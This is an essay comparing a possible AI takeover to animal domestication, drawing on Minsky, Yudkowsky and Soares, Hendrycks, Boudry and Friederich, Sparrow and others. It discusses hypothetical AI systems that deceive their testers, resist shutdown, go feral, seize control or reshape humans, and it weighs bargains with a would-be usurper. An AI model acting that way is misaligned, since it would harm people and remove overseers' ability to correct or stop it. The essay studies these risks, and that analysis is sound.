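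Street dogs fit poorly into theories designed for farm animals and pets. They have no owner to be released from, and they already make many of their own decisions. Kymlicka and Donaldson distinguish domesticated citizens from *liminal* animals, such as urban wildlife, which have a right to live among people without taking part in a shared scheme of cooperation. Street dogs are domesticated by ancestry but often live more like urban foxes. Sterilising them may spare many puppies an early death, but it also takes away a kind of independence that most pedigree dogs have already lost.

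A breed cannot suffer or enjoy anything, so its disappearance need not harm its last members. Suppose only ten Suffolk Punch horses were left, all healthy and well kept. If they had no more foals, none of the ten need be any worse off. People might still want to save the breed for its history or its genes, and they could do so without wronging the horses if the foals would have good lives. But keeping the breed pure would mean stopping the mares from mating with other horses. If the horses could choose their own mates, they might have plenty of healthy foals, and the Suffolk Punch would still disappear.

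## Whether a more powerful AI would keep humans and alter them

Darrach's magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." In the same article, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Many of his colleagues thought this was optimistic, and 15 years was a common guess. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. The failed forecast was about timing, so it is little evidence of what a machine would do with control.

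In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, as Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari wrote that anyone who wants to know how superintelligent beings might treat ordinary people should start with how people treat less intelligent animals. He admitted that the analogy is imperfect, but thought it was the best one we can observe.

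The history of domestication suggests an argument with four premises:

1. A keeper maintains a population only while the population serves some purpose of the keeper's.
2. The keeper ends up with the version that serves it best, as people ended up with far more dogs than wolves.
3. The size of the population follows the keeper's interests.
4. Better tools let the keeper change the population faster.

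Suppose all four also hold for an AI with power over people. It would keep us only if it had a use for us or liked us, would change us to suit that purpose, and would decide how many of us there were. It could also change us much faster than people bred dogs. The argument is not meant to show that any AI will gain such power.

Nearly all the evidence for these premises comes from animals domesticated by humans. Leafcutter ants offer a partial check on whether other keepers also change what they keep. They have farmed fungi for millions of years, and the fungi have evolved swollen tips that the ants eat, so a keeper doesn't need human plans or feelings to have this effect. But ants and people both evolved by natural selection, and an AI may not behave like either.

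### Workers and horses

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief expected workers to become less important in production, as horses did when tractors arrived. As tractors replaced them, American farms got rid of most of their horses and mules.

AI has not yet replaced people to anything like that extent, even in AI research. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wrote in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful AI tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Neither figure covers physical work such as nursing or plumbing.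 These two leading companies still need people, but Anthropic's figure rose so quickly that it would be unwise to assume the need will last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would very probably kill us all. On the book's website, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* points out that a person working with a chess program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. This was not yet true in 2005, when two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. People can therefore remain useful for some years after a machine overtakes them, as mules did on cotton farms.

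Economists' standard reply to the worry about usefulness is *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 machine parts or pack 10 boxes, while a person can design one part or pack one box. The AI is better at both, but it gives up designing ten parts for each box it packs, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person packs the boxes and the AI gives the person between one and ten parts for each.

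This shows that people could still find work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Horses could still haul things after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. Feeding people also takes land, about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person worldwide. Solar panels on that much land might produce 20 kilowatts on average, about 200 times the power a human body uses. An AI that could use the electricity would lose by using the land to feed a person instead, unless that person was worth more to it than the 20 kilowatts.

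People could live on their land without selling their work if the AI respected their ownership of it, but comparative advantage wouldn't stop the AI from taking the land. Unlike horses, workers can also vote to tax what machines produce and live on the proceeds. That could matter a great deal over the next few decades, but it would not protect people from an AI that had already taken control.

A species can also outlast its usefulness. Americans still keep millions of horses for pleasure and feed wild ones at public expense. The first premise covers these horses only if "purpose" includes affection and principle, which makes the premise almost true by definition. We then can't use it to predict what an AI would do unless we already know what the AI values.

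Rats, house mice and most street dogs live among people without serving anyone's purpose. Humans might survive in a similar way in places an AI had no use for. Unlike broiler chickens, we can feed ourselves, so we would not necessarily die out if an AI lost interest in us. The greater danger would be that it wanted the land or the energy. People destroyed much of the habitat of large wild mammals by farming it, usually without wanting to get rid of the animals.

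### Altered people and stand-ins

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that kept humans would be unlikely to keep us as we are. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also on the book's website, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. Although people are fairly symmetrical, it could rearrange our atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive or engineer better ones. It would then probably store them using as few resources as possible, as egg producers do with hens.

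They chose symmetry because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty, but they think the same argument applies to those too. They are responding partly to the AI company xAI, which hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value people as a source of both. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* similarly argues that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better options than us.

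Yudkowsky and Soares's book also rejects the idea that an AI would keep people as pets, according to a student's summary from Bucknell University (2026). Their website's discussion of cattle suggests why. They expect that there would be many fewer cows if people could make beef and milk without them, because cows are not especially fun to keep. Horses are a partial exception, because people did enjoy keeping them.

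In the more extreme version of their argument, the AI replaces humans with stand-ins. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* includes a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. An AI kills everyone, then fills galaxies with "puppet shows" in which vaguely human-shaped figures act out exaggerated behavior that satisfies drives the AI acquired in training. Those drives might have led it to deal pleasantly with real people during training, because nothing else could satisfy the drives then. Once the AI could build whatever it liked, it could satisfy them better with something that took fewer resources. People similarly make artificial sweeteners, which satisfy a taste that evolved for energy-rich food but provide almost no energy.

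An AI that cared about people a little might still alter them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to conservationists who value nature but would happily remove mosquitoes that kill children. They suggest that it might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or copy human minds into a simulation and let the first copy to seize power rule the rest. They use these examples to show how slight concern could go wrong, but they expect that an AI would not care about people even that much.

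Domestication is good evidence for one part of this argument, that keepers reshape animals when they want a product from them, as they did with meat chickens. Affection does not reliably prevent this, as the pug shows. Minsky's lucky outcome could therefore still involve altering humans a good deal.

Keepers sometimes try to prevent change, as zoos often do with endangered species because they value the wild population as it is. An AI that valued humans in that way would have a reason to leave us alone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this kind of concern is a very small target that current training methods are unlikely to hit. This is the main point in dispute, and evidence about animals can't settle it because it depends on how training shapes an AI's goals. The symmetry example may make the target look smaller than it is. AI companies train their systems on an enormous amount of human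 writing and try to make them care about people, whereas no one made a comparable effort to make egg producers care about hens. However, a system may behave well during training for reasons that would not make it treat people well once it had more power.

The second and fourth premises are also in tension. People spent thousands of years altering horses because they could not build anything better for pulling loads. When tractors arrived, nobody tried to breed a horse that could compete with one. An AI with tools good enough to redesign people quickly might also be able to build what it wanted from scratch. It would then have a reason to alter us only if it wanted the result to still be human, or wanted something only living people could provide.

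### How many people and how fast

The history of farm animals strongly supports the third premise. Farmers bred many more chickens and let the number of draft horses fall, and the animals' welfare had little to do with either decision. Street dogs are an exception, because their numbers depend mainly on refuse and disease rather than on what people want.

An AI could value humanity highly and still keep very few humans. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an essay that argues against preserving most of humanity, accepts some of the reasons for keeping people but points out that they don't require anything near our present numbers. Suppose an AI wanted only to preserve our genetic variety. A population with an effective size of *N* loses a share of about 1/(2*N*) of its variety each generation:

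1 ÷ (2 × 5,000) = 0.01%

An effective population of 5,000 would lose only about 1% of its genetic variety over 100 generations, or 2,700 years. The actual headcount might have to be several times larger, but that would still be only about one person for every few hundred thousand alive today. But an AI that profited from having more people could increase our numbers, as farmers did with chickens, without making our lives any better.

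Genome editing already allows faster change in some traits, such as disease resistance in pigs, but temperament depends on too many genes to edit easily. The claim that an AI could quickly make people docile therefore assumes it would first make large advances in genetics.

### AI systems as the domesticated animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think AI systems are currently in the position of domesticated dogs, because people select AI systems and not the other way around. They define domestication by control over reproduction, which for an AI means deciding which systems to develop, copy and release. OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Developers also have reasons to get rid of systems that deceive or threaten their users, much as breeders put down dogs that bite.

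Boudry and Friederich were replying to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, new systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more widely than others. He argues that companies and governments competing with rivals will adopt the most effective systems and hand more decisions to them. He expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints, because scruples would make them less competitive.

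Small advantages could add up quickly. Suppose ruthless systems start at 1% of those in use, and the ratio of ruthless systems to others grows by 10% each time companies replace their systems. Ruthless systems would make up half the total after about 48 rounds. A LessWrong discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, applies similar reasoning to AIs that care a little about people. Competition with less caring AIs could eliminate them even if many existed at first.

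Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Hendrycks's three conditions, yet most dogs are friendly. The result of selection depends on who selects and what they want. Competition can even improve safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works, but they point out that breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genes.

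I think that last comparison helps Hendrycks. Breeders who selected chickens for fast growth also got birds with lameness and heart failure. Developers who select AI systems for commercial success could likewise get traits nobody wanted. A plane crash is also much easier to notice than a system that deceives its testers. Boudry and Friederich are right that competition need not produce selfish AI, but the friendliness of dogs doesn't show that developers can reliably select for friendliness in AI.

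Unlike the foxes that Belyaev's team graded for tameness, a capable AI might know what it was being tested for and behave well only until it had passed. Boudry and Friederich reply that deception can't explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because the AI would need to be selfish already to hide it. But to have a reason to deceive, an AI would need only some goal that its developers would remove if they found it, and ordinary errors in training could produce one. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, and say only that it would not be a case of natural selection.

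They also set aside another argument, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards, so even a complete answer to Hendrycks would not show that AI is safe. They do not claim that domesticated systems must be harmless either. Some breeders select dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives a more popular version of the case for domestication. It acknowledges that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. It recommends making AI as submissive as the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want people to eat it. Developers might achieve this more easily than farmers, since an AI doesn't start with an animal's instinct to survive. But an AI could still resist shutdown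 in order to pursue its other goals, and developers would have to prevent that too.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could favor the AI systems best at resisting people if such systems "go feral". Feral systems would copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing power. Human control could also weaken more gradually. If AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, people may still approve each release but have little influence over what they approve. Boudry and Friederich argue that the AI would be choosing deliberately in this case, so the selection would not be blind. The outcome for people would then depend on what the AI was selecting for.

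People could control which AI systems exist and still come to depend on them. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) compares this to wolves approaching human campfires for warmth and scraps. He imagines a "dog life" in which AI orders people's groceries, detects illness before they have symptoms and arranges their social lives. In a "cat life", people accept help but can still refuse it and leave. Minsky raised a similar worry in 1970, telling Darrach that switching off a computer that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

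Jones describes dependence rather than domestication in the biological sense, because nothing in his examples changes people's genes. But his account needs fewer assumptions than the others, since it doesn't require the AI to want anything from people. According to the commensal account, nobody planned the wolves' dependence on people either.

### Keeping people for mutual benefit

Some people expect an AI to protect humans as farmers protect honeybees, because they pollinate crops and would be hard to replace. This reason applies only if we have something the AI could not easily make for itself. An AI might also be unsure whether we would prove useful. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that it should spare people and the rest of the biosphere because it will later know much more. It might be able to recreate us after wiping us out, but that could take more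 effort than leaving us alone, and the people it recreated would have less reason to trust it.

This argument would be persuasive if, for example, keeping people used a millionth of the AI's resources and there were a 1% chance that they would turn out to be worth a thousandth of those resources. The expected benefit would then be a hundred-thousandth of its resources, ten times the amount used to keep them. But the AI could get much of the same benefit from a few thousand people, or perhaps from stored DNA and detailed records. Uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to keep some part of humanity, but not necessarily eight billion people living as they choose.

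Unlike sheep or chickens, humans can also offer a deal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that developers make AI systems very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A cautious AI might then prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on taking over.

Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability *p* and give the AI everything, while failure would leave it with nothing. An AI that cared only about the average result would refuse any share smaller than *p*. For a very cautious one, satisfaction might rise only with the tenth root of its resources. It would then accept any certain share *x* for which:

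x^(1/10) ≥ p, so x ≥ p^10

This AI would settle for about 0.6% of everything if a takeover had a 60% chance of success, but it would demand about 90% if the chance were 99%. People could therefore make a good bargain with a cautious AI while it was likely to lose a fight, but they would need some way to hold it to the bargain once it was likely to win.

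## Whether well-treated dependents can be free

Suppose an AI takes control and then treats people well. They are numerous and healthy, and the AI rarely interferes with what they do. On one common view of freedom, *negative liberty*, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. By that standard, these people have lost very little freedom.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that they would be slaves. He takes his account of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an older republican tradition in which being free means having no master. According to Pettit, one agent *dominates* another to the extent that three conditions hold:

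1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder can use it without having to respect what the people affected judge to be in their interests. A tax inspector who must follow laws that citizens can challenge and change interferes with people but doesn't dominate them. A slave owner who never uses his whip still dominates the people he owns, because only his own wishes restrain him. Such power can shape lives even when it isn't used, as it did when enslaved women married early for protection.

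Sparrow applies this account to Minsky's remark about people becoming pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but only for as long as the owner chooses. People living under a superintelligence would be in the same position, and good treatment would not make them free. The argument holds even if dogs don't mind having owners. Cochrane may be right that a contented dog loses nothing, but most adults make long-term plans that a more powerful agent could cancel.

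Pettit also proposes an everyday check, the *eyeball test*. People who don't dominate one another can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow thinks nobody could pass this test with a superintelligence. People would know they survived only because it let them, so they would try to please it and would struggle to make plans without first guessing how it would react. He adds that many women and employees will recognise this from their experience of people who could make trouble for them at will.

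### Whether a friendlier AI would help

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our good would still hold arbitrary power over us, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and stop it when they are not convinced.

Developers might instead build an AI that asks people what they want and does it, like a civil service. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But citizens can vote out a government that ignores them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would follow their wishes only as long as it wanted to. This reply is convincing for a single AI that nobody can resist, but weaker for systems that people can still switch off, or for several systems that limit one another's power.

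The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that will never want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but answers that the AI would still dominate us because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if the AI *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build this into a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with such limits would count as an agent. Fixing its goals would also be risky, because the designers might have misunderstood people's interests.

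An AI that will never want to harm us differs little from one that could never want to. Both would have the same physical power, and people would be equally safe under either. If making harmful wishes impossible is enough to end domination, it is hard to see why making them extremely unlikely would do nothing to reduce it.

Matthew Kramer made a similar objection to Pettit in *Liberty and Domination* (2008). He imagined a man so much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours that he could easily rule them. The man hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours are no less free because of him, since there is practically no chance that he will interfere. A republican would say that they are merely lucky. The two sides can agree about everything the man will do and disagree only about whether his unused power in itself makes his neighbours less free.

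Even someone who sides with Kramer has a practical reason to worry about AI, because small risks add up over a long time. If a kind AI had a 0.1% chance each year of turning against people, the chance that it stayed kind for a thousand years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

### Preferring security

People might accept that they would be unfree and still choose to live this way. Someone who has lived through war or famine could reasonably give up a say in government for lasting peace and good health. We can use Pettit's three conditions to identify domination, but not to decide how much safety or comfort would make up for it. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks we should see that prospect as a threat.

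People already make smaller trades of this kind. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, cites an analysis of insurance claims in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Some writers conclude that people should stop driving. Krook then imagines a much more capable car that must prevent harm and won't take you to your best friend's birthday party because it is raining. The car's estimate of the risk may be correct, but you might still think the decision was yours.

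Krook starts from the assumption that no reward can adequately make up for a loss of autonomy, which someone who prefers security can reject. He compares comfortable people under an AI to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery described. That history is a good reason to distrust a keeper's account of how contented its dependents are. But it doesn't show that autonomy outweighs everything else, because enslaved people suffered in many ways besides losing their freedom.

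A better reason for caution is that the choice might be irreversible. A patient who lets a doctor decide on her treatment can change her mind next week, but people who gave an AI overwhelming power could not take it back if they came to regret it. They would be secure only as long as the AI had goodwill toward them, and they would also be choosing for descendants who had never agreed.

### Losing influence without a takeover

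People could also lose control gradually, without any AI seizing power. Even Jones's "cat life" is free in Pettit's sense only while leaving remains a real option. Being allowed to leave would be of little use to people who, like street dogs, could wander off but had nowhere else to find food.

Krook describes how the option could disappear even if the AI were benevolent. Once its advice is reliably better than people's own judgement, anyone who ignores it does worse, so following it makes sense each time. Institutions then begin to favour decisions made by AI, and people get out of practice at making their own.

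He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, though she was well enough to tour the world. "I just want my life back," she told the judge. Her case shows that a capable person can live in material comfort and still badly want to run her own life. Spears could appeal to a court, which eventually ended the arrangement, but people who depended on a superintelligence might have nobody to appeal to.

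The evidence that people are already losing skills is limited. Krook cites a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work, conducted by Microsoft researchers and others. Those with more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking. But they may have trusted it more with easy tasks, and people can make less effort without losing the ability to think critically.

AI might also change what people want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI can reduce people's control over their future even if it does what they intend and doesn't seek power, because its recommendations influence what they later intend. In their simulations, an AI advised people without lying to them or coercing them. The simulated people's goals could change drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other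 influences. The simulations assume that advice affects people's values, so they show how small effects can accumulate, but not how strongly AI affects real people.

People might not notice the change. In one theory that Mitelut and colleagues discuss, the brain produces a feeling of control when the result of an action matches its prediction. We can't tell from that feeling where the wish to act came from. The eyeball test relies on people usually sensing when someone has power over them, but a person might feel at ease with an AI that had shaped most of their preferences.

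Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should protect people's future options as a separate goal. They add up the value of the goals open to a person and apply a penalty when an action makes any of those goals less valuable. Suppose a person has three goals worth 5, 3 and 2, and an AI proposes an action that would raise the first to 12 but eliminate the other two. A simple sum favours the action because the total rises from 10 to 12, but the penalty counts against it because two goals are lost.

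Their penalty doesn't prevent this because it multiplies the value a reduced goal has left, which here is zero. Subtracting twice the lost value would work, since the proposal would then score only 12 − 2 × 5 = 2. The fix is easy, but the mistake shows how a rule for protecting choice can fail when someone loses an option completely.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of regaining it, so dependence alone doesn't qualify. People can keep that influence without supervising every decision, as long as their institutions let them challenge decisions and change the rules.

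By this standard, a country that relied on AI to run its power grid would not be disempowered if it could replace the system within a few years, but a country might be disempowered even though it still held elections, if the winners could no longer change anything important. Permanence would be hard to establish, since even a century without influence wouldn't prove that people could never recover it. Sienicki and Sienicki also acknowledge that the classification involves value judgements. Someone who preferred security could accept their description of such a future but deny that it was a catastrophe.

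### Why reliable AI may leave little independence

People who want to be able to leave an AI's care need to keep the skills to live without it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use an evolutionary model to study how much of this independence would last. People in the model either rely on AI or keep independent skills, which takes time and resources and so reduces how many children they have. If the AI fails, only the independent people have children. The table shows relative numbers of children when independence reduces them by 30%, as in Lo and Zhao's example.

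| | Normal generation | Generation when AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps independent skills | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relies on AI | 1 | 0 |

Consider a family line in which a share *f* of each generation keeps independent skills. If independence costs a fraction *c* of offspring and AI fails in a generation with probability *p*, the line's average long-run growth rate is:

p × log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)

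The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single generation with no children ends the line. The growth rate is highest when:

f = p ÷ c

If *p* is greater than *c*, everyone in the most successful line stays independent. Suppose instead that AI fails in 3% of generations, or about once in 33. The most successful line then keeps 0.03 ÷ 0.3 = 10% of its members independent. After 32 normal generations and one failure, it would be about 14 times as large as a line that kept half its members independent, because having that many independent members makes a line grow much more slowly in normal generations. It would also be about four times as large as a line that kept only 1% independent, which would lose nearly everyone in the failure, and a line with no independent members would have died out.

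If AI failed a tenth as often, in only 0.3% of generations, the best share would fall to 1%. A failure would then cut the next generation to 0.7% of the previous one. So as AI becomes more reliable, fewer people can manage without it when it fails.

Independence also matters for control if, as Lo and Zhao assume, people can restrict AI systems only in proportion to the share of people who can live without AI. In their illustration, at least 40% of people must be independent for restrictions to make an AI system better off helping humans than serving itself. Selection would maintain that share only if AI failed in at least 12% of generations.

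In the main part of the model, failures affect AI systems in a similar way. Systems that share software and hardware can fail together, and people may first restore the ones that helped them, so helping people acts as insurance. Rarer failures make this insurance less valuable, unless people also reward helpful systems in normal times. It loses its value once AI systems can restore themselves well enough. More reliable AI could therefore reduce both people's independence and the AI's reasons to help them.

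Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model treats independence as an inherited tendency, but people mostly learn skills such as farming and medicine, and can relearn them. It also assumes nobody who relies on AI has children during a failure, which makes independence look more valuable than it would be in a milder breakdown.

Selection between family lines is also slow. The 33-generation example covers about 900 years. If people lose their independence within decades, it will be because schools stop teaching certain skills and employers stop paying for them. People could also decide to fund more independence than selection would favour, as countries fund armies they hope never to use. Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may need to do this.
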